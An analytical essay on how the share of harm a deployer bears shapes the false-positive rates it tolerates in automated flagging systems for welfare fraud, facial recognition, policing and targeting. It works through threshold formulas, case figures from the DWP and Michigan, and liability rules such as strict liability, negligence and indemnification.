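# How the Bearer of a System's Errors Shapes the Failure Rates Deployers Tolerate

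## False positives, thresholds and who pays for mistakes

Police forces, welfare agencies, shops and armies use automated systems to pick out people, places or objects for further action, such as a benefit claim to investigate, a face that matches a watchlist, a street to patrol or a building to strike. The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system on people, and the developer is the one that built it. An affected person is anyone the system makes a decision about, and usually neither chose the system nor paid for it. When a system picks out the wrong person, that person bears most of the harm, but the deployer decides how many such mistakes to tolerate. If organisations take less care over harm that others bear, the amount of error a deployer accepts should depend on who bears the consequences, and a legal rule or an audit that shifts those consequences should change that amount.

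### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a flag on a person, place or object that is not what the system is meant to find. A false negative is a case that the system should have found but missed. (Some writers reverse these labels. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call a decision positive when it benefits the person, so a wrongly refused loan is a false negative in their terms.) The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are what the system is meant to find. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that the system flags, but the two can differ widely.

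In a hypothetical set of 100,000 benefit claims, 2% are fraudulent, and a screening system catches 80% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims, missing 400, and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. Only about 25% of its 6,500 flags are correct (its precision), even with a false positive rate of 5%, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to one. A vendor could truthfully say that the system classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a system that flagged no claims would classify 98% correctly.

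A base rate of 2% is realistic. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, estimated fraud at 2.2% for the financial year ending 2026 (quoted in The Canary, 2026). DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) calculates overpayment rates as percentages of spending, so the share of claims may differ. In *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on welfare fraud algorithms, Gilman (2026) gives an improper payment rate of 10.6% for American unemployment insurance in 2019. Gilman also notes that intentional fraud made up about a quarter of overpayments before the pandemic, which puts the fraud rate under 3%.

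During the pandemic, criminal groups used stolen identities to claim benefits, and estimated fraud rose to between 11% and 15% of benefits paid. At a base rate of 11%, the system in the example would flag 8,800 fraudulent claims and 4,450 honest ones, raising its precision to 66% with no change to the software. The 80% catch rate might well not hold for this different kind of fraud, however. A precision figure from one programme or year therefore does not carry over to another. Rare fraud is also harder to detect, Gilman says in Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), because programmers have too few real examples to build on, and both kinds of error increase.

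What counts as a false positive depends on what the system is supposed to find. The DWP's figures are 2.2% for fraud, 0.6% for claimants' mistakes and 0.4% for officials' mistakes. If the agency overpaid someone through its own mistake, flagging that person is correct when the target is wrong payments but a false positive when the target is fraud. A deployer can therefore raise its measured precision by widening the target. This is harmless if a flag leads to a corrected payment, but it matters a great deal if the flag leads to a letter accusing the claimant of cheating.

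### Moving the threshold

Most systems give each case a score, ideally an estimate of the probability that the case is of the kind the system is meant to detect. The decision threshold is the score above which the deployer flags a case or acts on it. Raising the threshold removes both wrong and right flags, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Suppose the system in the example would catch half of the fraud and flag 1% of honest claims at a higher threshold, and catch 95% of the fraud and flag 15% of honest claims at a lower one.

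| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,900 | 100 | 14,700 | 11% |
| As in the example | 1,600 | 400 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Higher | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |

The trade-off between catching frauds and flagging honest people changes with the threshold. Moving from the middle row's threshold to the lower one catches 300 more frauds but flags 9,800 more honest people, about 33 for each extra fraud caught. Moving from the middle row's threshold to the higher one flags 3,920 fewer honest people but misses 600 more frauds, which is between six and seven fewer people flagged for each extra fraud missed.

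The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is, not on anything in the software. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on applying fairness methods to working systems, gives an example in which a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, so the best threshold is a probability of 0.91. If the two are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. Deployers, though, respond to how bad each error is for them.

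A deployer can also reduce both errors at once, with better data, a better model or more human checking. These all cost money, whereas moving the threshold is nearly free. Cofone and Strandburg expect deployers to spend too little on such improvements when outsiders cannot easily tell how much better a system could have been, and to direct too much of what they do spend at the errors outsiders are most likely to notice and blame on them.

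### Who bears each error

*Fairness On The Ground* points out that in cancer treatment, false positives and false negatives both fall on the same patient, so it is fairly easy to argue for whatever leaves patients best off. That argument is harder to make in the four fields that matter most here, because the two kinds of error fall on different people.

In welfare fraud detection, a false positive costs the claimant income and may bring a repayment demand, a penalty and a fraud finding that appears in later background checks. A false negative costs public money, and the agency's managers have to explain it to auditors and legislators. In facial recognition, where software compares a face with a list of wanted or banned people, a false positive means that police stop or arrest a stranger, or that a shop ejects an innocent customer. A false negative lets a wanted or banned person go unnoticed.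 In a shop, the owner then loses stock to theft. In policing, the harm falls mostly on the next victim, and affects the police only through blame.

Predictive policing software ranks places or people by the crime it expects from them. Its false positives subject residents to extra patrols and stops when no crime was going to happen, and its false negatives leave victims elsewhere without a patrol. These errors are hard to count because when a flagged street stays quiet, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred someone. Police also record more of what happens on streets where they spend more time.

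Military targeting divides the harm from errors most sharply between the deployer and outsiders. A false positive can kill a civilian, and no appeal or compensation can undo that. A false negative leaves alive an enemy fighter who may go on to kill the deployer's own soldiers. The armed force therefore suffers directly from false negatives but only indirectly from false positives, so if the division of harm affects the error rates deployers tolerate anywhere, it should do so in war.

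The split also varies within a field, depending on who is affected. Cofone and Strandburg argue that members of dominant groups who get wrong decisions complain, appeal and otherwise create problems for the decision-maker, while weaker groups often lack the power to punish anyone. By that reasoning, two agencies with the same software and the same law could face quite different consequences for the same mistake.

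### How costs return to the deployer

Some of the harm from false positives returns to the deployer, most immediately as wasted staff time, because somebody has to work through the false flags. This expense rises with every false positive and doesn't depend on a lawsuit, but it can be small. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that one DWP system had marked as high risk over three years were legitimate. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, put the money spent on pointless checks at about £4.4 million. If that sum covers the same 200,000 cases, each needless investigation cost the department about £22, not counting the worry and paperwork for the claimant.

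Damages can be far larger, but they come late, and only if an affected person finds out what happened, finds a lawyer and wins or settles. According to Gilman, Michigan's unemployment agency settled one class action for $20 million in 2024, after its automated system made over 40,000 fraud accusations between 2013 and 2015. By the time damages are paid, the officials who set up a system may have changed jobs. If an employer or another party pays in place of the person found liable (indemnification), the official who chose the threshold may be unaffected.

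Political and reputational damage comes in jumps. Thousands of separate mistakes may do a deployer no harm until a newspaper or a parliamentary inquiry connects them, and the damage can then be enormous. The Dutch government, for example, resigned in January 2021 over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud.

The remaining way false positives can hurt the deployer is through retaliation or lost cooperation. Witnesses stop talking to the police, shoppers go elsewhere, and relatives of a dead civilian shelter the other side's fighters or join them. These harms are hard to trace to any particular error, and they often fall on a different unit or a later commander. In welfare, lost cooperation may even save the agency money, because eligible people who fear an accusation stop claiming.

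A deployer can also profit from its errors. Gilman reports that the penalties Michigan collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year after it automated its fraud findings, and false positives brought the agency income for as long as it kept that money.

*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), a mathematical paper on the risks of classification systems, proves that the best threshold rises with the cost of a false positive. It lists regulatory penalties, resource constraints and reputational damage among the things that raise that cost. The deployer's cost share, written *s*, is the fraction of the harm that it bears by any route.

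### Observing what a deployer tolerates

The tolerated failure rate is the error rate at which a deployer keeps using a system, whether the deployer knows the rate or chooses not to measure it. Deployers seldom announce this rate, so an outsider has to infer it from their actions.

At the threshold in the worked example, a flag has on average a one in four chance of being right, and the weakest flags have less. By the same arithmetic that gives 0.91, a deployer who chose this threshold deliberately is acting as if a missed fraud were at least three times as bad as a false flag. That may be sensible if a flag leads to a phone call, but it is hard to defend if a flag stops someone's income.

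A threshold is evidence of the errors a deployer tolerates only if the deployer really chose it, and often it did not. The deployer may have kept the vendor's default or set the cut-off according to how many cases its staff could handle. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam investigated an average of 1,000 welfare recipients each year, those with the highest risk scores. A cut-off of that kind probably reflects the number of investigators more than any view about acceptable error. Narayanan (2025) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that most of the literature comparing decision policies avoids the question of where the threshold should be, sometimes by assuming a fixed amount of a resource to hand out.

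Another sign is how long a system stays in use after the deployer learns of its errors. Court rulings, internal memos and similar documents can establish when the deployer knew. Gilman writes that by 2014 enough bad cases had reached Michigan's administrative judges to alert the agency, but it did not halt its automatic fraud findings until 2015. Delay can also reflect practical constraints as well as indifference. Michigan had laid off nearly its whole fraud investigation unit when it brought the system in, so switching it off would have left few people to do the work. The measure also fails for a deployer that never checks for errors, which is why the definition covers choosing not to measure.

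The amount of checking before action is perhaps the most telling sign, because it determines how many false flags turn into harm. Suppose investigators review all 6,500 flags in the example, confirm every fraud and clear nine in ten of the honest claimants. The agency then penalises 490 honest people instead of 4,900, with the same software and threshold. Narayanan thinks developers and deployers resist such protections partly because reviews require staff, and saving on staff was a large part of the case for automating. He also describes vendors who sell full automation and then, when errors surface, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision. Reviewers who approve every flag don't prevent any errors, so the useful figure is how often reviewers overturn a flag.

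A low threshold with careful review may do less damage than a high threshold with no review, so anyone who relies on only one of these signs will misjudge some deployers.

### Why false positives go uncounted

All of this assumes that somebody knows the error rate, but records of false positives are usually poor. Many affected people never learn that a system flagged them, or why. Gilman writes that most benefits claimants have no idea when an algorithm is judging them. Those who do learn of an accusation often don't contest it. Across the United States, 44.8% of people accused of food stamp fraud waive their right to a hearing, and in Colorado 67% do. Some of them are presumably guilty, but most claimants have no lawyer, and an honest person who gives up looks the same in the files as a fraudster with no defense.

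This can greatly distort the statistics. Suppose that half of the 4,900 honest people in the example contest the flag and a third of those win. The agency's files then contain about 817 mistakes in 6,500 flags, an apparent precision of 87%, when the true figure is 25%.

Deployers could find the true error rate if they wanted to. Cofone and Strandburg describe the usual methods: review a sample of cases more intensively, check later whether past decisions were right, or at least compute error rates on the data used to train or test the model. The last method takes the least work but is the least reliable, since performance in the field can be much worse than in a trial. According to Big Brother Watch, when the DWP launched its housing benefit system, it cited a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. Over three years of use, only about one in three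 were. Sampling only flagged cases is also not enough, because it measures precision but misses false negatives.

False negatives are also hidden, because successful fraudsters do not report themselves, but agencies have reasons to look for them. American states must audit a representative sample of food stamp cases. Gilman notes that states face penalties for overpayments but not for underpayments, and that the official underpayment rate is an underestimate. An underpayment differs from a false accusation, but both are errors that harm the claimant.

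## How the share of harm a deployer pays moves its threshold

A deployer deciding whether to act on a flag can weigh what it stands to gain against what it stands to lose. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a person when the flag is right, *H* the harm when the flag is wrong, and *p* the probability that the flag is right. *B* includes any loss that the deployer avoids by not missing the case. A decision-maker who counted all of the harm would act when the expected benefit, *pB*, exceeded the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*H*. A deployer that pays only its cost share, *s*, of the harm acts when

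*pB* > (1 − *p*)*sH*

and solving for *p* gives its decision threshold:

*p* > *sH* / (*B* + *sH*)

Suppose that a right flag is worth 1,000 and a wrong one does 9,000 of harm, in any currency.

| Cost share *s* | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 |

At a cost share of zero, the deployer acts on anyone who has any chance of being the right target. At 0.05, it requires a higher chance, but still a much lower one than the full harm would justify. If 100 people are flagged and each flag has a 40% chance of being right, acting on all of them brings 40,000 of benefit and 540,000 of harm. The deployer pays 27,000 of that harm and gains 13,000 overall, while the combined loss to everyone, including the deployer, is 500,000.

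As the deployer's share of the harm, *s*, increases, the threshold rises steeply at first and then flattens. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.1 lifts the threshold by 0.47, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.08. So where wrong flags do much more harm than right flags do good, bearing even a small share of the harm should raise the threshold a lot. The threshold depends on the product *sH*, so an outsider can infer only a limited amount from it. A deployer that bears 5% of a harm of 9,000 chooses the same threshold, 0.31, as one that bears all of a harm it believes to be 450.

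The deployer may not receive all of the benefit either. A police force that bore 5% of the harm from wrong stops and received 5% of the benefit from right ones would choose a threshold of 0.90, the same as if it bore all of the harm and received all of the benefit. A deployer therefore chooses a low threshold only if its share of the harm is small relative to its share of the benefit.

### Staff time and gains from mistakes

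Each case also takes staff time, which costs the deployer *k* whether the flag is right or wrong. The threshold becomes (*k* + *sH*)/(*B* + *sH*). If *k* is 100, a deployer that pays none of the harm still has a threshold of 0.10, because a flag needs at least a one-in-ten chance of yielding 1,000 to cover the 100 spent on staff time. For a deployer that pays all of the harm, the same staff cost only raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91. Staff costs therefore matter mainly for deployers that pay little of the harm, and even then they have little effect if checks are cheap. Each needless housing benefit check seems to have cost the DWP about £22. If a right flag were worth £1,000, that would give a minimum threshold of about 2% for a deployer that pays none of the harm. Automating the casework lowers *k* and therefore this minimum.

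Some deployers also gain from wrong decisions, for example by collecting a debt a person does not owe. If the deployer keeps an amount *G* from each wrong decision, its threshold is (*k* + *sH* − *G*)/(*B* + *sH* − *G*), or zero if the numerator is negative. With *s* at 0.05 and *k* at 100, the threshold is 0.38 when *G* is zero, 0.22 when *G* is 300, and zero when *G* is 550. Above 550, the agency makes money even by accusing people it knows are innocent. Michigan's unemployment agency may have been in this position while it kept its fraud penalties, though guilty people paid some of them.

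### Spending on accuracy

A deployer that pays a small share of the harm will also spend less to avoid mistakes. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, derived this result for a company that sometimes injures strangers and can buy safety equipment. Society does best if the company keeps buying until the last piece of equipment costs as much as the harm it prevents. But the company multiplies that harm by the probability that a court will make it pay, which plays the same role as *s*, so it stops buying sooner.

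Suppose half of a deployer's flags are wrong, and a second reviewer who costs 300 per flag would catch half of the wrong ones without dropping any right ones. The review would prevent an average of 2,250 of harm per flag, so it is well worth its cost. But a deployer with a cost share of 0.05 would save only about 113 per flag, so it will not pay for the review. It would pay only if its share exceeded about 0.13.

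A deployer with a low threshold also has little reason to pay for better software, because information is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. With a threshold of zero, the deployer would act on everyone regardless. With a threshold of 0.10, it benefits from software that can identify flags with less than a 10% chance of being right, but it gains nothing from learning whether a flag's chance is 50% or 90%, because it would act in either case.

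Posner notes that having to pay for invented accidents gives a company no reason to buy safety equipment, because the equipment would not have prevented the claims. By the same reasoning, *s* should include only costs that fall when the deployer makes fewer mistakes. Posner also points out that victims who expect no compensation have a reason to protect themselves, which offsets part of the loss. The offset is probably small for automated flags. A claimant can keep old payslips, but a shopper can't do much to stop a camera from mistaking them for someone else.

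Deployers' preferences presumably influence developers too. Kumar (2025), in *Pricing AI Model Accuracy*, models two vendors that compete on false positive and false negative rates, and finds that each earns more by improving the rate on which it already leads. Buyers in this model bear all the harm from both kinds of error. If they bore little of the harm from false positives, they would pay little for a lower false positive rate, and vendors would have less reason to reduce it.

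### Origins in the theory of trials

The formula comes from a 1968 legal article in which John Kaplan used decision theory to ask how sure a court should be before it convicts. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, his answer was to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *Dg*/*Di*), where *Dg* is the badness of acquitting a guilty person and *Di* is the badness of convicting an innocent one. Koppl (2018) describes the rule as convicting if the expected costs of acquittal exceed its expected benefits. Replacing *Dg* with *B* and *Di* with *sH* gives the deployer's threshold. Unlike Kaplan's court, which weighs both harms in full, the deployer uses its own costs.

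Posner widened the question from single verdicts to whole procedures. He argued that courts should minimise the sum of error costs and direct costs, such as the time of judges and lawyers, and so should not spend a dollar to prevent 99 cents' worth of error. Manne's *Error Costs in Digital Markets* describes how antitrust scholars adopted this approach, now known as error-cost analysis, from the late 1970s. Manne credits a 1974 article by Ehrlich and Posner with first applying decision theory to judicial decisions, but Kaplan had done so six years earlier.

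The required strength of evidence also depends on the base rate. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal standards amount to a minimum likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence must be if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. For the deployer, this minimum is *sH*/*B* multiplied by the number of innocent people per guilty one. With 49 honest claims per fraudulent one, as in the earlier benefit example, the evidence must be at least 441 times more probable under guilt for a deployer that pays all of the harm, but only about 22 times for one that pays 5%.

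In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe objected that legal scholars had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials, and that these methods conflict with other important values. This is a serious objection to calculating verdicts in court, but a much weaker one to using the formula to predict what a self-interested deployer will do.

Setting a threshold is also difficult because people react to it. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that simply weighing the two errors suits medical decisions and decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver, but not punishment for past acts. A lower threshold for punishment deters some wrongdoing but also discourages harmless behaviour by people who fear being punished by mistake. Stopping a suspicious payment is closer to licensing, while a fraud penalty is a punishment. If fear of penalties stops eligible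 people from claiming, a figure for *H* based on wrong flags will omit the harm to them, because the system never flagged them.

### Recent models

*Regulation of Selection Technologies* (Obidzinski and Verdier, 2026) models a monopoly, such as a bank screening for money launderers. The firm chooses its price and the quality of its screening, and customers then decide whether to obey the law, knowing that the firm may turn them away. Because the firm considers only its own profit, it neglects both the damage done by the criminals it serves and the loss to the honest customers it excludes. It sometimes drives out every lawbreaker when society would be better off if it served both lawbreakers and honest customers, and it sometimes does no screening when it should.

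Obidzinski and Verdier note that regulators often punish banks for serving criminals but seldom for excluding honest people. Takáts (2011), which they discuss, treats the accuracy of screening as fixed and finds that banks facing higher fines for missed reports lower their threshold for reporting a transaction. The formula gives the same result, because a fine for a miss adds to *B*. At *s* = 0.05, a fine of 1,000 would lower the threshold from 0.31 to 0.18. Obidzinski and Verdier also let the firm choose its accuracy. In their model, a higher fine for misses can lead the firm to raise its price and screen less well, and can leave honest customers worse off. The neglect of people wrongly excluded carries over to police suspects and benefit claimants, but the price effects do not, because suspects and claimants are not buying anything.

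Cofone and Strandburg infer a deployer's incentives from its system's errors. They propose that when a system of middling quality makes one kind of error much more often than the other, the deployer should have to justify the imbalance and disclose more about the system. The deployer could rebut the presumption that the imbalance is wrong, because some imbalance is right. Denying food stamps to a family that needs them, they argue, is almost certainly worse than giving them to one that doesn't, so a good system would err towards granting them.

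The direction of an imbalance can depend on whether one compares error rates or counts. In the benefit example, the middle threshold looks lenient by rate, because it missed 20% of the frauds but flagged only 5% of the honest claims, and harsh by count, because it flagged about 12 honest people for every fraud it missed. Neither comparison establishes whether the threshold is right without some estimate of *B* and *H*.

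The analysis so far treats the threshold as separate from the software, but engineers often train a model to avoid the more harmful kind of error by penalising it more heavily. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works, using models that diagnose chest X-rays and classify photographs. It compared models trained with errors on one category counting 99 times as much as errors on others with models trained without this weighting, whose predictions were adjusted for it afterwards. For pneumonia, adjusting afterwards gave an average weighted prediction error of 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 from weighted training. The measured usefulness of the final diagnoses was about 6% higher for pneumonia but no different on average for two other conditions.

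The proposed explanation is that heavy weights leave the model little to gain from learning. With weights of 99 to 1, the best output for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia is already 0.92, and for a patient with a 50% chance it is 0.99, so telling the two apart barely reduces the penalty. The results come from medical scans and everyday photographs, and the effect could be quite different in size for fraud or face data. Still, they favour estimating probabilities first and applying the error weights later, which would also let a deployer respond to a change in its share of the harm without retraining.

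### Where the rule may fail

Officials may care about the people they wrongly accuse. Suppose an official at a deployer with a cost share of 0.05 counts the harm that falls on others at a fifth of its full value. The threshold then rises from 0.31 to 0.68. Because the threshold rises steeply at low cost shares, even modest concern for others could bring it most of the way to its level under full liability. How much concern officials have is a question for experiments.

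Staff numbers, rather than the rule, can also determine the cut-off, as they probably did in Rotterdam. A change in *s* then matters only if it raises the threshold above that cut-off.

The formula also assumes that the deployer knows *p*. Manne distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where only the possible consequences are known, and from ignorance of both, which he thinks is the usual condition of antitrust courts. Many deployers are probably not much better informed. A deployer that believes 60% of its flags are right, when the true figure is 25%, may harm many people while trying to apply a threshold of 0.5. This mistake is hard to distinguish from indifference, because a deployer that bears little of the harm from its errors has little reason to count them. One test is to tell a deployer its true error rate without changing the share of the harm it bears. If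 it then raises its threshold or adds checks, it probably lacked information, but if it carries on as before, its small share of the harm becomes the likelier explanation.

The person who sets the threshold may face different consequences from the organisation. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of officials who worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining people unnecessarily. If blame adds 4,000 to the official's loss from a miss, the threshold at *s* = 0.05 drops to 0.08. At *s* = 1 it is 0.64, so making the organisation pay for all the harm would not restore the threshold to 0.90.

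Posner describes a pressure in the other direction. Police and prosecutors usually find it cheaper to convict guilty people than innocent ones, which gives them a reason to screen out the innocent before trial. That reason weakens as courts become more likely to convict the innocent. Benefit agencies would feel a similar pressure if wrongly accused people regularly fought their cases and won, but the pressure can't be strong in food stamp fraud cases because so many of the accused waive their hearings.

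## What theory predicts for liability rules and audits

A lawsuit raises a deployer's cost share only if a wronged person claims and wins. If the deployer bears the harm in no other way, *s* equals the chance of a successful claim, *q*, times the award as a fraction of the harm. If 5% of wronged people win full damages, *s* is 0.05. In the running example, where a correct flag is worth 1,000 and a wrong one does 9,000 of harm, the threshold is then about 0.31. If awards cover only half of the harm, *s* is 0.025 and the threshold falls to 0.18.

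Several probabilities multiply to give *q*. If half of the wronged people learn that a system flagged them, 40% of those make a claim, and a quarter of the claims succeed, *q* is 5%. If the deployer had to notify everyone, and the newly informed people claimed and won as often as the others, *q* would double and the threshold would rise from 0.31 to 0.47. The deployer also pays its own lawyers, win or lose. If *q* is 5% and each claim costs 1,000 to defend, a wrong flag costs the deployer an average of 200 in legal fees on top of 450 in damages, and the threshold rises from 0.31 to 0.39.

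Damages awards often fall short of the harm. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, that courts sometimes leave out losses that are hard to measure and are likely to misjudge losses that money can't replace. Damages for a death tend to follow lost earnings, so they are low for children and the elderly. Much of the harm from false positives, such as a night in a cell or a public accusation of theft, is also hard to measure or can't be replaced with money.

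The textbook remedy for a low claim rate is to multiply damages by 1/*q*. When *q* is 0.05, a multiplier of 20 brings *s* back to 1 and the threshold to 0.90. (If awards cover half of the harm, the multiplier has to be 40.) But a claimant who lost 9,000 would collect 180,000, so many more people would presumably sue. If *q* doubled to 0.10 while the multiplier stayed at 20, *s* would be 2 and the threshold 0.95, which is stricter than the harm justifies. Fines paid to the state could raise the deployer's costs without giving claimants an extra reason to sue.

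### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a deployer owes damages for every wrong flag that causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it owes them only if it took less care than the law requires.

In Shavell's basic model, a potential injurer spends *x* on care, an accident then has probability *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimizes the total *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Strict liability makes the injurer pay exactly that total, so the injurer chooses that level. Negligence leads to the same level if courts set the legal standard there, because spending less exposes the injurer to damages and spending more gains nothing. Under negligence, however, courts have to work out the best level of care and observe the actual level, whereas under strict liability they only have to measure the harm.

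Careful deployers will use a system more under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of drivers, who drive too much under negligence because they owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit despite taking care. For a deployer, the activity is scanning faces or scoring claims. Suppose a camera with proper checks costs 100 a day to run and still causes an average of 300 a day in harm to people it wrongly identifies. A careful deployer under negligence will install one wherever it expects more than 100 a day in benefit, but under fully enforced strict liability only where it expects more than 400. Courts rarely ask whether someone should have driven less, partly because they can't easily find out how much anyone drives. They could easily establish the number of scans from software logs, but would still find it hard to determine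 the right number.

Shavell finds that liability matters less when the victims are customers who know the risk, because they pay less for a risky product or go elsewhere. Benefit claimants and police suspects can't go elsewhere. Shoppers can, but few know how often a particular shop's cameras misidentify people, so a shop would gain few customers by spending money on accuracy.

When only some wronged people sue, negligence can produce more care than strict liability. If half of all flags are wrong, the second reviewer in the earlier example is worth paying for under strict liability only if *s* exceeds 0.13, because the review only halves the deployer's expected damages. If negligence law requires the review, paying for it removes the damages entirely, so it is worthwhile once *s* exceeds 0.07. That advantage disappears if having to prove carelessness halves a claimant's chance of winning.

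*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines hypothetical cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. It concludes that opaque and unpredictable software could make fault and causation very difficult to prove, even for an expert with access to the defendant's documents, training data and logs. Causation should be easier to show for many false flags, since an agency's files may record that it stopped a payment because of a score. Fault is harder to show, because any useful threshold produces some wrong flags, so a single mistake doesn't show that the deployer chose its threshold carelessly.

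### Buying a signature

A negligence rule also pushes deployers towards precautions that a court can observe. As Shavell points out, the legal standard can't include precautions that a court can't observe, so a negligence rule gives deployers no reason to take them, while strict liability does.

A court can see that a named employee approved a flag at 10:42, but it can't easily see whether the employee looked at the evidence. Suppose the law treats any recorded human approval as sufficient care. A glance and a signature cost 20 per flag and catch almost nothing, while the real review costs 300. With *q* at 0.05 and full awards, an unreviewed flag costs the deployer an average of 225 in damages, so it will buy the signature, which removes the same liability as the real review for a fifteenth of the price. Under fully enforced strict liability it would buy the real review, because that saves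 2,250. (Under strict liability with *s* at 0.05 it would buy neither.)

Better training data and a better-chosen threshold are even harder for a court to see than a careful review. A deployer worried about negligence claims will therefore tend to spend on documents, training certificates and sign-offs before it spends on accuracy. Uncertainty about the legal standard probably strengthens this tendency. In Shavell's model, people who fear that a court will underestimate their care take more care than the standard requires, and a deployer with that fear would add more of the measures a court can see. Courts could counter this by asking how often reviewers overturn flags.

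### Limited assets, immunity and contracts

A company can't pay more than it has, so a developer with 100,000 in assets and 1 million in valid claims against it pays at most a tenth of the harm. It also won't want full insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses it would never otherwise pay. One remedy is vicarious liability, which makes another party with more money and some control, such as an employer or a large customer, pay for the harm.

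Public agencies seldom run out of money, but immunity can limit what victims recover, much as insolvency does. In the United States, qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Schwartz (2016), in *How Governments Pay*, notes that this protection makes it difficult to win even for people whose rights officials did violate. Winning may be harder still when the software is new, since few earlier rulings will have established what the law forbids.

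Contracts determine how the developer and the deployer divide whatever damages remain. The developer controls the quality of the scores, and the deployer controls the threshold and the review. If they split the damages under strict liability and each acts only in its own interest, neither does enough to prevent harm. Suppose an improvement to the model would cost 1,500 and prevent 2,250 of harm. A developer that pays half of the damages would save only 1,125, so it won't make the improvement. The deployer could contribute to the cost, but it has little reason to offer if its cost share is low. If the developer instead promises to cover all of the deployer's damages, the deployer can lower its threshold at the developer's expense.

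*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use the log of exchanges between a person and an AI system to decide who controlled each step, and divide liability accordingly. California already bars companies from using a system's autonomy as a complete defence. Yao's examples mostly involve assistants that carry out tasks for a user. A flag is a simpler case because the system recommends and a person acts, so the log will often show that the person was in control.

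### When the operator takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

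Blaming the operator can be fair when the operator could have caught the error. Yao discusses two lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A court faulted them for failing as gatekeepers, and they could have looked the cases up. But a caseworker with two minutes per flag and no explanation of the score can't make a comparable check, and disciplining that caseworker gives the manager who set the threshold no reason to change it.

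Blaming reviewers for errors does not necessarily make them more careful. A reviewer who approves a wrong flag can say that the system recommended it, while one who clears a guilty person personally chose to override the system. If supervisors punish wrong clearances more than wrong approvals, reviewers will approve nearly every flag.

Making operators pay damages themselves could lower the total that anyone pays. Employers nearly always indemnify American police officers, and Schwartz explains in *Who Should Pay for Police Misconduct?* that ending this could leave victims without lawyers, because civil rights lawyers usually take a share of what the client recovers. If a court awards 900,000 against an officer who can pay 45,000, a lawyer on a one-third share gets 15,000 instead of 300,000, and may well refuse the next case. Removing indemnification would then reduce *q* as well as the amount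 collected. Some cities get part of this saving while still indemnifying officers. Schwartz describes defence lawyers who threaten to withhold indemnification to get a lower settlement, or tell juries that an officer will pay punitive damages that the city later covers.

Schwartz favours arrangements that compensate victims in full and still cost the officer something. Campaigners in Minneapolis unsuccessfully proposed one in 2016, under which each officer would have carried insurance. The city would have paid the basic premium and the officer any increase.

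### Whether governments respond to damages

The argument so far depends on the deployer wanting to avoid paying damages. That is a reasonable assumption about a shop, but the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that it fails for governments, because the money belongs to taxpayers and officials respond to votes. A damages award changes officials' behaviour only if it has political consequences, and these may be weak or may even favour the conduct that led to the award. If voters want aggressive fraud detection, for example, an agency can keep making mistakes and paying damages for them indefinitely.

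Gilles (2001), in *In Defense of Making Government Pay*, replied that damages do deter and that Levinson had neglected qualified immunity. Gilles argues that immunity already protects rights infringements that benefit society, which leaves liability only for conduct so bad that its ideal amount is zero. On this view, damages cannot deter too much, and the only remaining question is whether they deter at all. Gilles also argues that lawsuits expose facts and help establish who was at fault, which could change behaviour even if nobody in government cares about the money.

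The argument from immunity applies poorly to thresholds. The ideal number of false positives is rarely zero, because a system that never flagged an innocent person would miss most of the cases it was meant to find. Damages could therefore deter too much, as with the multiplier that is too large. And if immunity protects all but the worst conduct, it will also protect most ordinary false flags. The argument about information applies much better, because affected people and the public often don't know that a system exists, let alone how often it is wrong.

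Damages can also hurt a government politically, because it can't spend the same money on things voters want. The political effect depends on the size of the payments. Schwartz calculates that police misconduct suits cost Minneapolis an average of $2.81 million a year from 2003 to 2019, or 0.14% of the city's 2020 budget.

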